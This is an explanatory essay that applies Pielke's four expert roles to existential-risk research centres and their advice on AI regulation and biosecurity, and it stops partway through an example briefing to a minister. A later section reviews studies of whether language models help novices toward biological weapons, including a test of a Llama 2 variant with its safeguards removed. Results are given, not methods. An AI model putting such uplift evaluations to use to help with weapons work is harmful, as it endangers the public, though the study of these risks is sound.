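# Pielke's honest-broker framework and the policy roles of existential-risk researchers

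## Pielke's four roles and how to tell them apart

The honest-broker framework classifies what scientists and other experts do when they take part in public decisions. The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. set it out in *The Honest Broker* (2007), a short book written mainly for working scientists. He distinguishes four roles, all of which he thinks a democracy needs, and warns against advocacy that passes for neutral science. Most of his cases come from environmental policy, but he also discusses drug approval and the Iraq war. The framework may also fit researchers who study existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and who advise governments on artificial intelligence and biosecurity. Few authors have applied it to them, so most judgements about their roles have to be inferred from Pielke's definitions.

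### Political disputes in scientific dress

In an interview for the Free Mind Podcast, Pielke recalls a student job at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, where ozone scientists kept saying that the world would be better off if policymakers understood science. When he later worked for the science committee of the House of Representatives, he found people in Washington complaining that scientists did not understand politics.

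Pielke's book is about what goes wrong when people conduct a political dispute as if it were a scientific one. In an article for the magazine *Regulation*, Pielke (2006) gives the example of a 2003 paper which argued that the climate of the twentieth century was unexceptional by the standards of the past thousand years. Opponents of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse-gas emissions, hailed the paper as "sound science", and the treaty's supporters called it "junk science". Pielke expected this of campaigners, but he was troubled that many scientists' judgments of the paper's quality matched their public positions on Kyoto. He says they matched perfectly but gives no count, so this is only his impression.

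In *Devaluing Science*, a review of the book, the law professor Jonathan Adler (2007) adds the example of the American debate over embryonic stem cells. Researchers stressed the cures these cells might bring, while opponents pointed to the promise of adult stem cells. Both sides cited studies, but they disagreed about the moral status of the embryo, which no study could settle.

### The four roles

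In March 2007 Al Gore told the US Congress that climate change was like a baby's fever, where parents go to the doctor and act if the doctor says to intervene. Pielke replied in a column, which he later collected in *Pielke's Perspective* (2015), that parents and doctors can deal with each other in several ways. He used the example of the feverish child to illustrate all four of his roles.

A pure scientist does research and takes no part in the decisions it might inform. A doctor in this role publishes a study showing that ibuprofen lowers fever, and parents can look it up if they wish. Pielke doubts that anyone stays in the role for long, because funders expect research to be relevant.

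A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions without saying what they should do. The parents ask about the benefits and risks of ibuprofen and acetaminophen (paracetamol), and the doctor tells them. Expert committees that advise on approving vaccines work roughly like this.

An issue advocate tries to reduce the scope of choice, the set of options that the decision-maker sees as available, in favour of a preferred policy. The doctor in this role hands over a packet and says to give it to the child. An advocate need not narrow the options to one. The philosopher Joe Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, counts pressing for a whole category of options as a milder form of advocacy. By that reading, a doctor who rules out waiting but leaves the choice of drug open is still an advocate.

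An honest broker of policy alternatives widens or clarifies the options and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. The doctor tells the parents they could wait and see or give one of several medicines, and describes what might follow from each option. Pielke likes to compare the role to a travel website, which lists flights without recommending a destination. People confuse the broker with the arbiter fairly easily. Roussos separates them by how active they are. The arbiter resembles "a human search engine", while the broker tries to understand the decision-maker's problem and helps construct answers that fit it.

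Pielke (2015) admits in *Five Modes of Science Engagement* that the word "honest" misleads some readers. It refers to a commitment to laying out the options, and an advocate can also be entirely truthful. He also thinks that one person can rarely be a broker or an arbiter on a heated issue, because everyone has biases and incomplete knowledge. Committees with a range of views do it better. Sometimes nobody needs to fill the role, because rival advocates together already cover the whole range of options.

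The four roles are ideal types. In the book's opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, Pielke says that real behaviour only comes closer to one role than to another. One person can also play several roles in the same period. Pielke has campaigned for a carbon tax and for reform of FIFA, football's governing body, while helping a National Research Council committee with arbitration and brokering. It therefore makes sense to classify each engagement, meaning one act of policy work such as a briefing, a consultation response or a campaign, rather than the person.

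### Choosing a role

The right role depends on the kind of decision, which Pielke illustrates with a thought experiment retold in an American Scientist review (2008). Fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming and have to decide whether to shelter in the basement. They all want to live, so they need to know the tornado's location, speed and strength. If the same people had to decide whether their community should permit abortion, more information would not settle their disagreement, because they want different things.

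Pielke calls these situations tornado politics and abortion politics. The economist David Pannell reproduces the book's list of contrasts in *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007), on his site Pannell Discussions. In tornado politics people want a comprehensive analysis so they can use it to evaluate their options, while in abortion politics they want a selective one to justify a decision they have already made. Pielke does not rank one above the other.

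The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Ask whether the people concerned broadly share the relevant values and whether the scientific uncertainty is manageable. If both hold, the case is tornado politics. If either fails, it is abortion politics.
2. In tornado politics, ask whether the expert is offering guidance on a specific decision. An expert who does so is a science arbiter, and one who does not is a pure scientist.
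3. In abortion politics, ask what the expert wants to do to the scope of choice. An expert who wants to reduce it is an issue advocate, and one who wants to expand or clarify it is an honest broker.

Pielke puts most political issues under abortion politics. The first step assigns a case to this category if the science is too uncertain, even though the label suggests a clash of values. A danger that everyone wants to avoid but nobody can estimate would therefore qualify. More research does not reliably move such a case out of the category. In the chapter of *The Honest Broker* on uncertainty, Pielke defines uncertainty as a situation in which more than one outcome is consistent with our expectations, and he notes that research often reveals more possible outcomes instead of fewer.

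Urgency also matters. If the child is deathly ill, Pielke says, the parents may ask the doctor to do whatever is necessary without consulting them. That goes further than any of the four roles because the doctor now decides, though the parents have chosen to let the doctor do so.

### The views of science and democracy underneath

Pielke's four roles come from crossing two disagreements, one of which is about how science feeds into policy. On the linear model, scientists establish the facts and policy follows. The weak version of this model holds that people must agree on the science before they can agree on what to do, and the strong version holds that the facts determine which policy is right. On the stakeholder model, the people who will use the knowledge have some say in how scientists produce it, and nobody expects policy-relevant science to be free of values.

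The other disagreement is about democracy. Pielke names one view after the US president James Madison, who expected competing factions to check one another. On this view, experts lend their knowledge to the side they favour or leave it for any faction to use. He names the rival view after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who thought ordinary citizens can take part only if someone else sets out the alternatives. Experts are useful in this kind of democracy because they can help set out those alternatives.

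| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| Madison's democracy | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Schattschneider's democracy | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

Pielke accepts that something like the linear model works in tornado politics. He objects to experts who apply it to abortion politics and expect a finding to settle the argument.

### Stealth advocacy

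Stealth advocacy usually starts with that expectation. The term, which Pielke credits to Robert Lackey of the US Environmental Protection Agency, means issue advocacy presented as pure science or as neutral factual advice. The expert narrows the policy options while claiming only to report what is known.

One of Pielke's examples is the claim that, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), we have to halve emissions by 2030. The claim omits the condition that we want a reasonable chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees. Governments negotiated that target, so the "have to" comes from politics. A podcast interviewer then offered Pielke another version, in which a scientist says that the world will probably miss the target without the cut, explains why this worries him personally, and calls for an end to oil. Pielke called that "perfectly fine". Both versions use the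 same science and call for action, but the second lets listeners distinguish the evidence from the scientist's preference.

Pielke is less clear about whether stealth advocacy has to be deliberate. He describes the stealth advocate as someone who seeks to hide, but also writes that intent "really doesn't matter". Two members of the US National Academy of Sciences once told him that they took no side on their issue and only wanted the public to understand it better. He answers that once an issue is politicised, the camps will use whatever an expert says about the science, which results in stealth advocacy. This seems to stretch the word too far, since it would count a scientist with no preferred policy as an advocate. The narrower definition is easier to apply, because an observer can seldom establish a motive but can compare what a document recommends with how its authors present it.

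Financial interests can bias advice that looks neutral in the same way. In 2005 a panel of 32 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted to keep three painkillers on sale. Ten of them had consulted for the manufacturers, and those ten voted 9 to 1 in favour of each of two drugs, Bextra and Vioxx. Without their votes, the panel would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. Pielke takes this as fairly clear evidence that the ties affected the votes. Companies may instead hire experts who already think well of their drugs, but a regulator who wanted neutral answers would have a problem either way.

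He thinks the practice harms science because people who come to see findings as an extension of scientists' politics will stop listening to scientists, even on questions that science can answer. He also thinks it harms policy because nobody is left to think of new options. While some scientists argued for or against regulating the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, others invented substitutes, which helped persuade industry to accept regulation. Pielke suggests that the argument might have gone on much longer if the inventors had joined it instead. This claim is counterfactual, and it applies to open advocacy as much as to hidden advocacy, so only the loss of trust is specific to concealment.

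### The Skeptical Environmentalist

Pielke's most detailed case is the dispute over *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (Cambridge University Press, 2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems were less severe than environmental groups claimed. Some of those groups campaigned to discredit him. A member of the Union of Concerned Scientists justified this by saying that opponents of clean energy would misuse the book. Pielke doesn't object, because such groups exist to push an agenda.

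Pielke does complain about the scientists who joined in. Some threatened to boycott the publisher. *Scientific American* ran a set of critiques under the heading "Science Defends Itself from The Skeptical Environmentalist". He remarks that "our political perspective defends itself" would have been more accurate, though far less authoritative.

Lomborg's critics reasoned that because his science was wrong, the politics of anyone who accepted it must be wrong too. Lomborg also relied on the linear model, presenting his statistics as the soundest basis for political decisions. But the model failed on the two topics where the sides actually discussed policy, because agreement on the facts was neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement on action. The sides agreed on what to do about the world's forests despite disagreeing about their state, and they disagreed about whether Kyoto was worth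 having even though they largely agreed on climate science.

Two topics from one controversy are too few to support a general theory, but they are a clear counterexample to the idea that the science has to come first. Pielke's further claim, that the affair lowered the standing of science in political debate, has much less support. The only figure he offers is that sales of Lomborg's book quadrupled after the *Scientific American* issue appeared, which shows that the attack publicised the book.

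### Open advocacy

Pielke calls issue advocacy "a noble calling" and tells his students that he does not care which role they choose, except that he recommends against stealth advocacy. Scientists are citizens and may campaign like anyone else. But he thinks there are plenty of advocates and too few honest brokers, and in much of the book he tries to recruit more brokers.

Pielke is warier of advocacy when it comes from an institution. In 2005 eleven national science academies wrote to world leaders, including those about to meet at the G8 summit, to urge specific action on climate change. The academies advocated openly, but Pielke still objected. He argued that policymakers consult academies because they trust them not to shape science to fit an agenda, and that an academy puts that trust at risk when it endorses one. He also argued that it gives up the chance to propose something neither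 side has thought of. Advocating openly therefore clears an academy of stealth advocacy, but it doesn't settle whether a body that others consult for neutral advice should campaign.

That question is relevant to the centres that study existential risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has been at the University of Cambridge since 2012. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) operated at Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a programme inside FHI and became an independent non-profit in 2021.

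## Sorting the policy work of three research centres by role

No published work appears to apply Pielke's four roles to CSER, FHI or GovAI by name. CSER had a natural occasion to do so in June 2021, when it and Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy launched a guide to policy work. A news item with the same title as the guide, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* (Kliampa, 2021), summarises what the speakers said and mentions neither Pielke nor his roles. The closest idea it reports is a suggestion by Ernesto Fernandez Polcuch of UNESCO to put "knowledge brokers" between scientists and policymakers, which describes go-betweens more than people who lay out options.

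The roles below are inferences from Pielke's definitions and the centres' own documents. They describe what researchers did in a given engagement, not whether it was the right role to take.

### Six engagements by CSER

Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes wrote the guide *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* (2021) to help researchers at CSER and similar institutions influence policy. They surveyed nine CSER experts, interviewed six and held a two-hour focus group with 26. They also interviewed one science-policy broker and one policymaker, both affiliated with CSER, for half an hour each. The guide is therefore the centre's account of its own successes and includes little from the people it advised.

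It contains six cases, which Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues (2024) retell in more detail in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*. Both versions describe the steps and skills involved more than the content of the advice, so the verdicts in this table are provisional.

| Engagement | Role | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on AI to the House of Lords | Science arbiter | The submission pressed for particular measures |
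| Bill on the welfare of future generations | Issue advocate | CSER only answered the drafters' factual questions |
| Foresight advice to the World Health Organization | Honest broker | CSER steered the exercise towards the risks it studies |
| All-party parliamentary group | Issue advocate | CSER stopped at comparing ways to represent future generations |
| Advice to the Cabinet Office | Issue advocate | CSER only assessed threats, or set out several responses to them |
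| Biological Weapons Convention workshop | Honest broker | The workshop report backed one proposal over its rivals |

After the House of Lords published an open call for evidence on AI, CSER researchers collected established and new findings in a shared document and diagrammed how the topics were related. When follow-up questions came, they gave each to whoever knew the subject best and cleared the answer with the co-authors. This is how an arbiter works, but the classification is the least certain of the six because parliamentary committees usually want to know what the government should do as well as what is true, and advice on what to do may well narrow the choice.

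CSER reviewed methods of foresight, the systematic search for emerging issues, for the World Health Organization. It then used workshops and interviews to design a foresight system with the organisation, and coached the organisation through the system's first use. By Roussos's distinction this is closer to brokering, because CSER helped construct the answer. The fit is loose because foresight identifies issues to think about, not policies to choose from. CSER had also sought out organisations to help, and it shared authorship of two publications to get "buy-in", so it was promoting its own methods, though not a policy.

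CSER began engaging with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, when it identified a shortfall in the negotiations. It asked an expert on the treaty what was achievable and invited stakeholders to a workshop, where each spoke for five minutes. CSER then submitted a workshop report to the convention. Giving equal time to people with different interests is about as close as a single event gets to the mixed committees that Pielke prefers to a lone broker. But CSER chose the topics. It also held the workshop under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot check whose views reached the report.

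The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the British prime minister, invited CSER to submit proposals. The researchers prepared recommendations with supporting evidence and presented them from a script to avoid missing key points. Rios Rojas and colleagues list knowing "how to frame policy interventions in a palatable way" among the useful skills for this work. Recommending a policy is advocacy even when the government has asked for it, and CSER did so openly. CSER also contributed to the Cabinet Office's threat assessments, which would count as science arbitration if CSER described the threats without recommending policy. A single label for all of CSER's work with the department would hide this difference.

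### The Future Generations group and bill

CSER's clearest case of advocacy started as research. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, then at Cambridge, surveyed how various countries represent future generations in government and considered what might suit the UK. A survey like this is brokering if it leaves the choice to the reader, but the three went on to recommend an all-party parliamentary group, an informal body of MPs and peers from several parties who share an interest. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both of CSER, report in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018) that the three then launched the group themselves in January 2018, and hoped it would be a "stepping stone" to a permanent place for justice between generations in the UK Parliament.

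The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study of CSER's influence, shows that the centre stayed close to the group. CSER hosted the group's secretariat for the first year, and the CSER researcher Haydn Belfield has been the liaison since 2019. The group held five events in Parliament on managing technological risks. Four CSER researchers spoke at them, and one of the four, Simon Beard, also wrote the group's report on the series.

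The group led to the bill. Lord John Bird became the group's co-chair in February 2019 and visited CSER the next month to discuss a campaign and a draft bill. CSER researchers advised on the drafting, and the bill included some of the original paper's recommendations. The campaign used a database of parliamentarians and their interests, and a campaigning organisation linked to *The Big Issue* magazine helped with strategy. Bird introduced the bill, which passed the Lords but ran out of time in the Commons.

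The researchers' work on the parliamentary group was advocacy, because they wanted one particular institution, built it and helped run it. One could defend the group as a kind of brokering, since members who think about the distant future may raise options that their colleagues overlook, but what the members later did does not change the researchers' own role. The bill is a simpler case, because it puts one policy before Parliament to adopt.

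The paper states its recommendation and the university publicises the result, so none of this was hidden. A parliamentarian at one of the five events may still have found it hard to see that the organising group, several of the speakers and the summary's author all had ties to a centre that had recommended the group. If nobody mentioned these ties, the audience could have taken the events for neutral briefings.

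### Research and lobbying

Cambridge submitted the case study to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research at British universities, which gives credit for effects outside academia. In the case study, the university describes CSER as an interdisciplinary research centre "dedicated to the study and mitigation" of risks of extinction or collapse. In the summary, it credits the centre's "research and lobbying activity" with making governments and AI companies give more attention to existential risk and introduce measures to reduce it.

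The two descriptions are compatible, because a centre dedicated to mitigation aims to change something. Rios Rojas and colleagues put it more bluntly in the 2024 chapter, calling existential risk studies "an action-oriented discipline". Still, a civil servant who knows CSER only as a Cambridge research centre would probably not expect it to lobby.

The case study's claims of influence may be inflated, because universities write these documents to earn a good score and much of the evidence consists of testimonials from allies, such as Bird's statement that his campaign would not have started without CSER. Its use of the word "lobbying" is more believable, because a university gains little by exaggerating that.

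Other engagements in the case study would count as issue advocacy. Partha Dasgupta, the chair of CSER, spoke to the Pope after a Vatican workshop in 2014 and encouraged him to include climate change in his speeches. CSER and FHI co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which suggested that AI researchers might sometimes need to assess risks before they publish. OpenAI delayed the release of some results in early 2019, and Cambridge presents the delay as a response to this recommendation.

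CSER had not settled what to call such work. In the 2021 guide, Rios Rojas and colleagues advise the centre to clarify how "science advocacy" differs from "lobbying" and how "providing information" differs from "advocacy", and to decide when an individual or the centre would want to do each. Under Pielke's definitions, providing information becomes advocacy when the expert uses the information to narrow the scope of choice. His definitions do not distinguish science advocacy from lobbying, because both are issue advocacy. Any difference lies in the method, such as approaching lawmakers directly.

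In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke warns that experts who call themselves science communicators without thinking through their role are on the way to stealth advocacy. The label "providing information" could hide advocacy in the same way. The guide's checklist for researchers also mixes the roles. It includes communicating uncertainty, which any expert should do. But it also includes using narratives that trigger an emotional response and showing politicians that the recommendations will not lose them votes. Those are a campaigner's tasks, so an arbiter who worked through the whole list would end up as an advocate.

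### A review for the United Nations

CSER has also produced a quite different kind of work, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025). The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council commissioned it as a basic introduction to global catastrophic risks and how institutions govern them. Sundaram and Mani write mostly as science arbiters.

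Sundaram and Mani compare rival definitions of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, counts only extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of potential. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, includes catastrophes that kill much of the world's population and leave the survivors unable to rebuild. Thresholds for the wider class of global catastrophes range from 10 million deaths to the deaths of a quarter of humanity. They say that no definition is settled, adopt a working one and call some of the thresholds arbitrary. The comparison is useful to a UN office because it shows that the office can choose a definition, and a narrower one leaves fewer hazards to plan for.

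The review is less detached about probabilities. It reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, also of FHI, estimates about a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century, including about 1 in 10 from AI, and it includes the criticism that these figures are subjective and neglect evidence. It then cites Cassidy and Mani, who put the risk of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as 1 in 6, against Ord's 1 in 10,000. These two eruption figures measure different things, because an eruption can threaten civilisation without ending humanity's prospects. Mani, who also co-wrote the review, argues that low estimates deprive volcanic risk of funding.

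The citation is open and takes up a few lines, so it doesn't change the review's role, but it shows how an arbiter's research priorities can enter a neutral survey. The review would have been advocacy if it had recommended funding volcano research before AI safety.

### Commissioned and uncommissioned work at FHI

Finland's foreign ministry paid for the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report on what the international community could do about such risks. The project was a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to Cambridge's case study, CSER inspired the Finnish government to commission the report.

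The authors collected 107 proposals from their own brainstorming and from workshops with other researchers. They removed duplicates and ideas that were too vague, too specific or irrelevant to diplomats. Each team member then scored the rest on difficulty, value and the resources already devoted to them. The team kept the top 15 and added two from categories that were otherwise missing. After closer study and expert advice, they cut the 17 to six and then to three. They recommended developing governance for research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, planning internationally for engineered pandemics, and building attention to and support for existential risk reduction.

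An honest broker would follow most of this procedure, and the appendix lists the discarded proposals with reasons. For example, a proposal for a UN forecasting body was discarded because an organisation for existential risk could decide for itself how much forecasting to do. The authors also warn that another group would very likely have come up with different ideas. In its account of the workshops, the Future of Humanity Institute adds that participants often gave lower ratings to direct measures such as stockpiling food, possibly because of "the bias of the expertise in the room".

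The report is nonetheless issue advocacy, because it ends with three recommendations. The University of Oxford announced that the authors "call on the international community" to recognise the value of reducing existential risk. They would have been honest brokers if they had given the ministry the six finalists, with the costs and drawbacks of each. The commission does not change this classification, just as the Cabinet Office's invitation did not change CSER's.

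The third recommendation also favours the authors' own field. They suggest that bodies commission further reports on existential risk and name FHI and CSER among the institutes that could write them. After feedback from a workshop, however, they dropped a proposal to dramatically increase research funding. Both facts are in the report, so readers can allow for the authors' interest when they judge the recommendation.

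*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), an academic journal article by Bostrom, arrives at far more drastic measures. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, states have limited power to police individuals, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and some people would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Devastation means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of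 global output for over a decade, so it need not be existential.

The article opens with a list of policy implications. In it, Bostrom writes that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to be generally able to handle inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions. He writes that narrower measures could give partial protection against biological risks, and mentions background checks in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

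He is more reserved in the body of the article. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes how surveillance could entrench despots and how a captured world government could end political progress, but he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments.

Going by that statement, Bostrom is a pure scientist, or close to one, analysing what would follow if a hypothesis were true. The surveillance passage has the same form as the claim about halving emissions by 2030, except that Bostrom states the condition. He presents the biological measures as possibilities, which resembles brokering. Other passages are closer to advocacy. He writes that we "should" use times of relative peace to build stronger ways to resolve international disputes, and he argues that waiting for a clear threat before developing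 surveillance could be too late, since a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond.

The article is therefore best read as research with some open advocacy in it. It is not stealth advocacy on the narrow definition, because Bostrom states his conditions and the opposing case. The danger is that the list appears far from the disclaimer. An official who reads only the first page will find the surveillance system but not Bostrom's refusal to judge whether the world should build it, and anyone who quoted the list without its conditions would turn the analysis into advocacy.

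### GovAI's mission and its proposals

GovAI says its mission is to help decision-makers navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI, by doing research and training people for the field. This statement doesn't show which of Pielke's roles it plays. It sounds like an arbiter or a broker, but an advocate can also claim to help people decide.

Its researchers' proposals are more specific. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and many co-authors, some from AI companies, argued that industry self-regulation would not be enough for the most capable models. It called for processes to set safety standards, requirements for developers to register and report, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. This is the milder kind of advocacy that Roussos describes, because the paper argues for government regulation in general but leaves open how strict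 it should be. The same year, Anderljung and Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, made the case for regulation to a wider audience in *Foreign Affairs*. An opinion article like this is easy to classify because readers expect the writer to take a side.

Official roles are harder to sort. When the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025, Anderljung was a vice-chair of the working group on companies' internal risk management. The chairs took comments from hundreds of participants and combined them into a single text. Gathering the views resembles brokering, but drafting the rules goes beyond advice and is closer to the role of the doctor whom the parents have asked to act. The Commission delegated the drafting but kept the final say over the code. Because Anderljung had already argued publicly for rules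 of this kind, the companies and campaigners who sent in comments could know where he stood.

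## How to check research for stealth advocacy

A document can be entirely accurate and still be stealth advocacy, so checking its facts is not enough. The four checks below compare what a document promotes with how its authors present it. They follow from Pielke's definitions, but he did not write the list.

| Check | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Do the authors state their value judgements? | They say whose interests they count and which risks they would accept | A contested moral view enters through a definition or a number that looks like a measurement |
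| Do they present serious alternatives? | They set out the policies that informed opponents favour, with the reasons for them | They compare their preferred policy only with doing nothing |
| Do they report contrary evidence? | They give null results and weak points as much room as alarming findings | They rely on studies that could not have come out the other way |
| Do they disclose funding and policy aims? | A reader learns who paid and what the authors want the government to do | A reader would have to search grant databases to find out |

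The role an expert claims determines how strictly to apply the checks. A science arbiter who tells a minister how fast a virus spreads does not have to list the alternatives to a lockdown. An open advocate can fail the second check without being a stealth advocate, because readers know to look for the other side elsewhere. A failure matters most when researchers present their work as neutral.

Even a failed check does not prove that anyone meant to deceive. Researchers who share an assumption may not notice it. They may leave out a rival policy because of a word limit, and people who study biological weapons sometimes withhold evidence because they think publishing it would be dangerous. So the sensible response is to ask the authors for what is missing. Several failures that all favour the same policy are more suspicious than one, though a sincere supporter of that policy could produce those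 too.

### Moral views in numerical form

Two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer (then at FHI) and Luke Kemp (then at CSER), have argued that it often fails the first check. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they criticised what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines three moral views. Transhumanists see value in exploring posthuman ways of living, total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, and strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future can outweigh effects on people today.

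Cremer and Kemp object that few people hold these views, although the research concerns everybody. They do not claim that the views are false. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They have no survey of the public on the full set of views and call for more research, so their claim that few people hold them is plausible but not well tested.

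Cremer and Kemp think vague definitions can hide moral assumptions better than explicit ones. Bostrom's definition openly treats a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, even if people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years, so a reader who disagrees can see what to reject. Ord's later definition refers to the destruction of "humanity's long-term potential" but leaves open what that potential is. Anyone applying the definition has to decide, and Cremer and Kemp warn that researchers can make a moral assumption in doing so without noticing.

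The same can happen in a calculation of expected value, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Suppose a programme would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today count, the programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Cremer and Kemp quote a low estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still come to exist if humanity stayed on Earth. If those people count equally, the programme saves 10 billion lives in expectation. Both calculations use the same science, but the moral choice to count future people equally makes the programme look more than a million times better.

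The probability can be subjective too. Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear how anyone could judge the accuracy of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate, and worry that personal intuitions are "made to appear objective by numbers". They add that the media repeatedly reported the figure as the chance of extinction, although Ord's definition is broader.

This is not a good reason to avoid numbers altogether, because "a serious risk" is just as subjective as "1 in 6" and harder to challenge. Ord also tells readers that the case for existential risk from AI is the most speculative in his book. An estimate passes the first check if its author explains where the probability came from and whose lives count, and preferably also shows the result under a rival moral view.

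Cremer and Kemp do not cite Pielke or use his roles, so the link to stealth advocacy is an inference. It is a fairly direct one, because an official who is given the figure of 10 billion without the assumption behind it is given a moral argument presented as a fact.

### Missing alternatives

Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field leaves out some options. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord recommends research on making advanced AI safe but does not recommend delaying or stopping its development. *Future Proof* (2021), a report for British policymakers that Ord co-wrote, repeats the recommendation. Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers who will consider bans in biology so rarely consider them in AI. They say they have found no convincing analysis to support the usual answer, which is that nobody could enforce a ban.

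On this account, the books and reports partly fail the second check, because they mention stopping but dismiss it too quickly for a reader to weigh it. Some readers thought Cremer and Kemp had made the same mistake. One complained online that they had ignored the case for speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, and had not explained how a democratic process could include future generations. These objections are fair but are not evidence of stealth advocacy, because Cremer and Kemp say openly that they want citizens' assemblies to judge the field's proposals.

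### Can AI help novices make biological weapons?

The third check is easiest to show with a dispute that began in 2023. That July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress that AI could soon help people cause large-scale destruction through biology. Vice President Kamala Harris gave a similar warning in November. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that people repeatedly cited the danger to argue for caution about open models, which anyone can download and modify.

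GovAI's *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) included biological weapons among its reasons for caution about open-sourcing. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn followed up every citation on the subject. Some led to statements by Anthropic, which had not published the underlying data. Others led to claims that their own author had labelled as speculation. One led to an experiment in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. 1a3orn also examined a later experiment, in which people with some biological training received two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one of them without its safeguards.

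The chatbots supplied worrying information, but neither experiment had a control group that used only the internet, so the researchers could not tell whether a search engine would have supplied it just as easily. In the discussion under the post, one of the second paper's authors agreed that the paper did not show that current open models made bioterrorism by non-experts significantly more likely, but still expected future ones to do so.

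1a3orn pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on AI safety, had funded GovAI and most of the groups it cited. The post suggests that the funder may have wanted to know the truth and the researchers overlooked the need for a control, or that the funder may have wanted citations to support a policy it had already chosen. The citations would be the same either way, so the third check can expose weak evidence but not the reason for it. The post is itself flawed, because it describes the GovAI paper as a call to ban powerful open models, although the paper says in a footnote that it does not claim existing models are too risky.

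*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes two later studies that, unlike these experiments, had controls. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence so far did not support the popular concerns. But the OpenAI and RAND studies tested only information and plans, while much of the difficulty of an attack may lie in laboratory work.

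Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models of mid-2025. The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those without. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

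The trial does not show that AI makes no difference. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and a later analysis of the pooled data estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues clearly pass the check for stealth advocacy because they report all of this and warn that models and users will improve, so their result should not be treated as a worst case.

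Newer evidence is mixed. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 study of computer-based tasks found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Before releasing its model Beam, the AI company Reflection ran a trial comparing Beam with the Chinese model Kimi K3 as an aid to planning. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledges that the trial had a small sample and a significant outlier, and covered only one pathogen. A trial that small could easily miss a real effect, and it involved no laboratory work.

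Developers continue to warn of the danger. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concern that its models could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats. Such a warning is some evidence, but it may rest on tests that outsiders cannot see, so a minister should give it less weight than a published trial.

### Two briefings for a minister

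Suppose a minister must decide whether to restrict the release of open models. An advocate of restrictions would begin by saying that the government should require a licence. The advocate would then stress the 4.16-fold result, the hints of a benefit in the laboratory trial and the age of the models it tested, and add that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so waiting for proof could be a mistake. All of this is legitimate if the advocate also reports that the trial found no significant difference in its main outcome.

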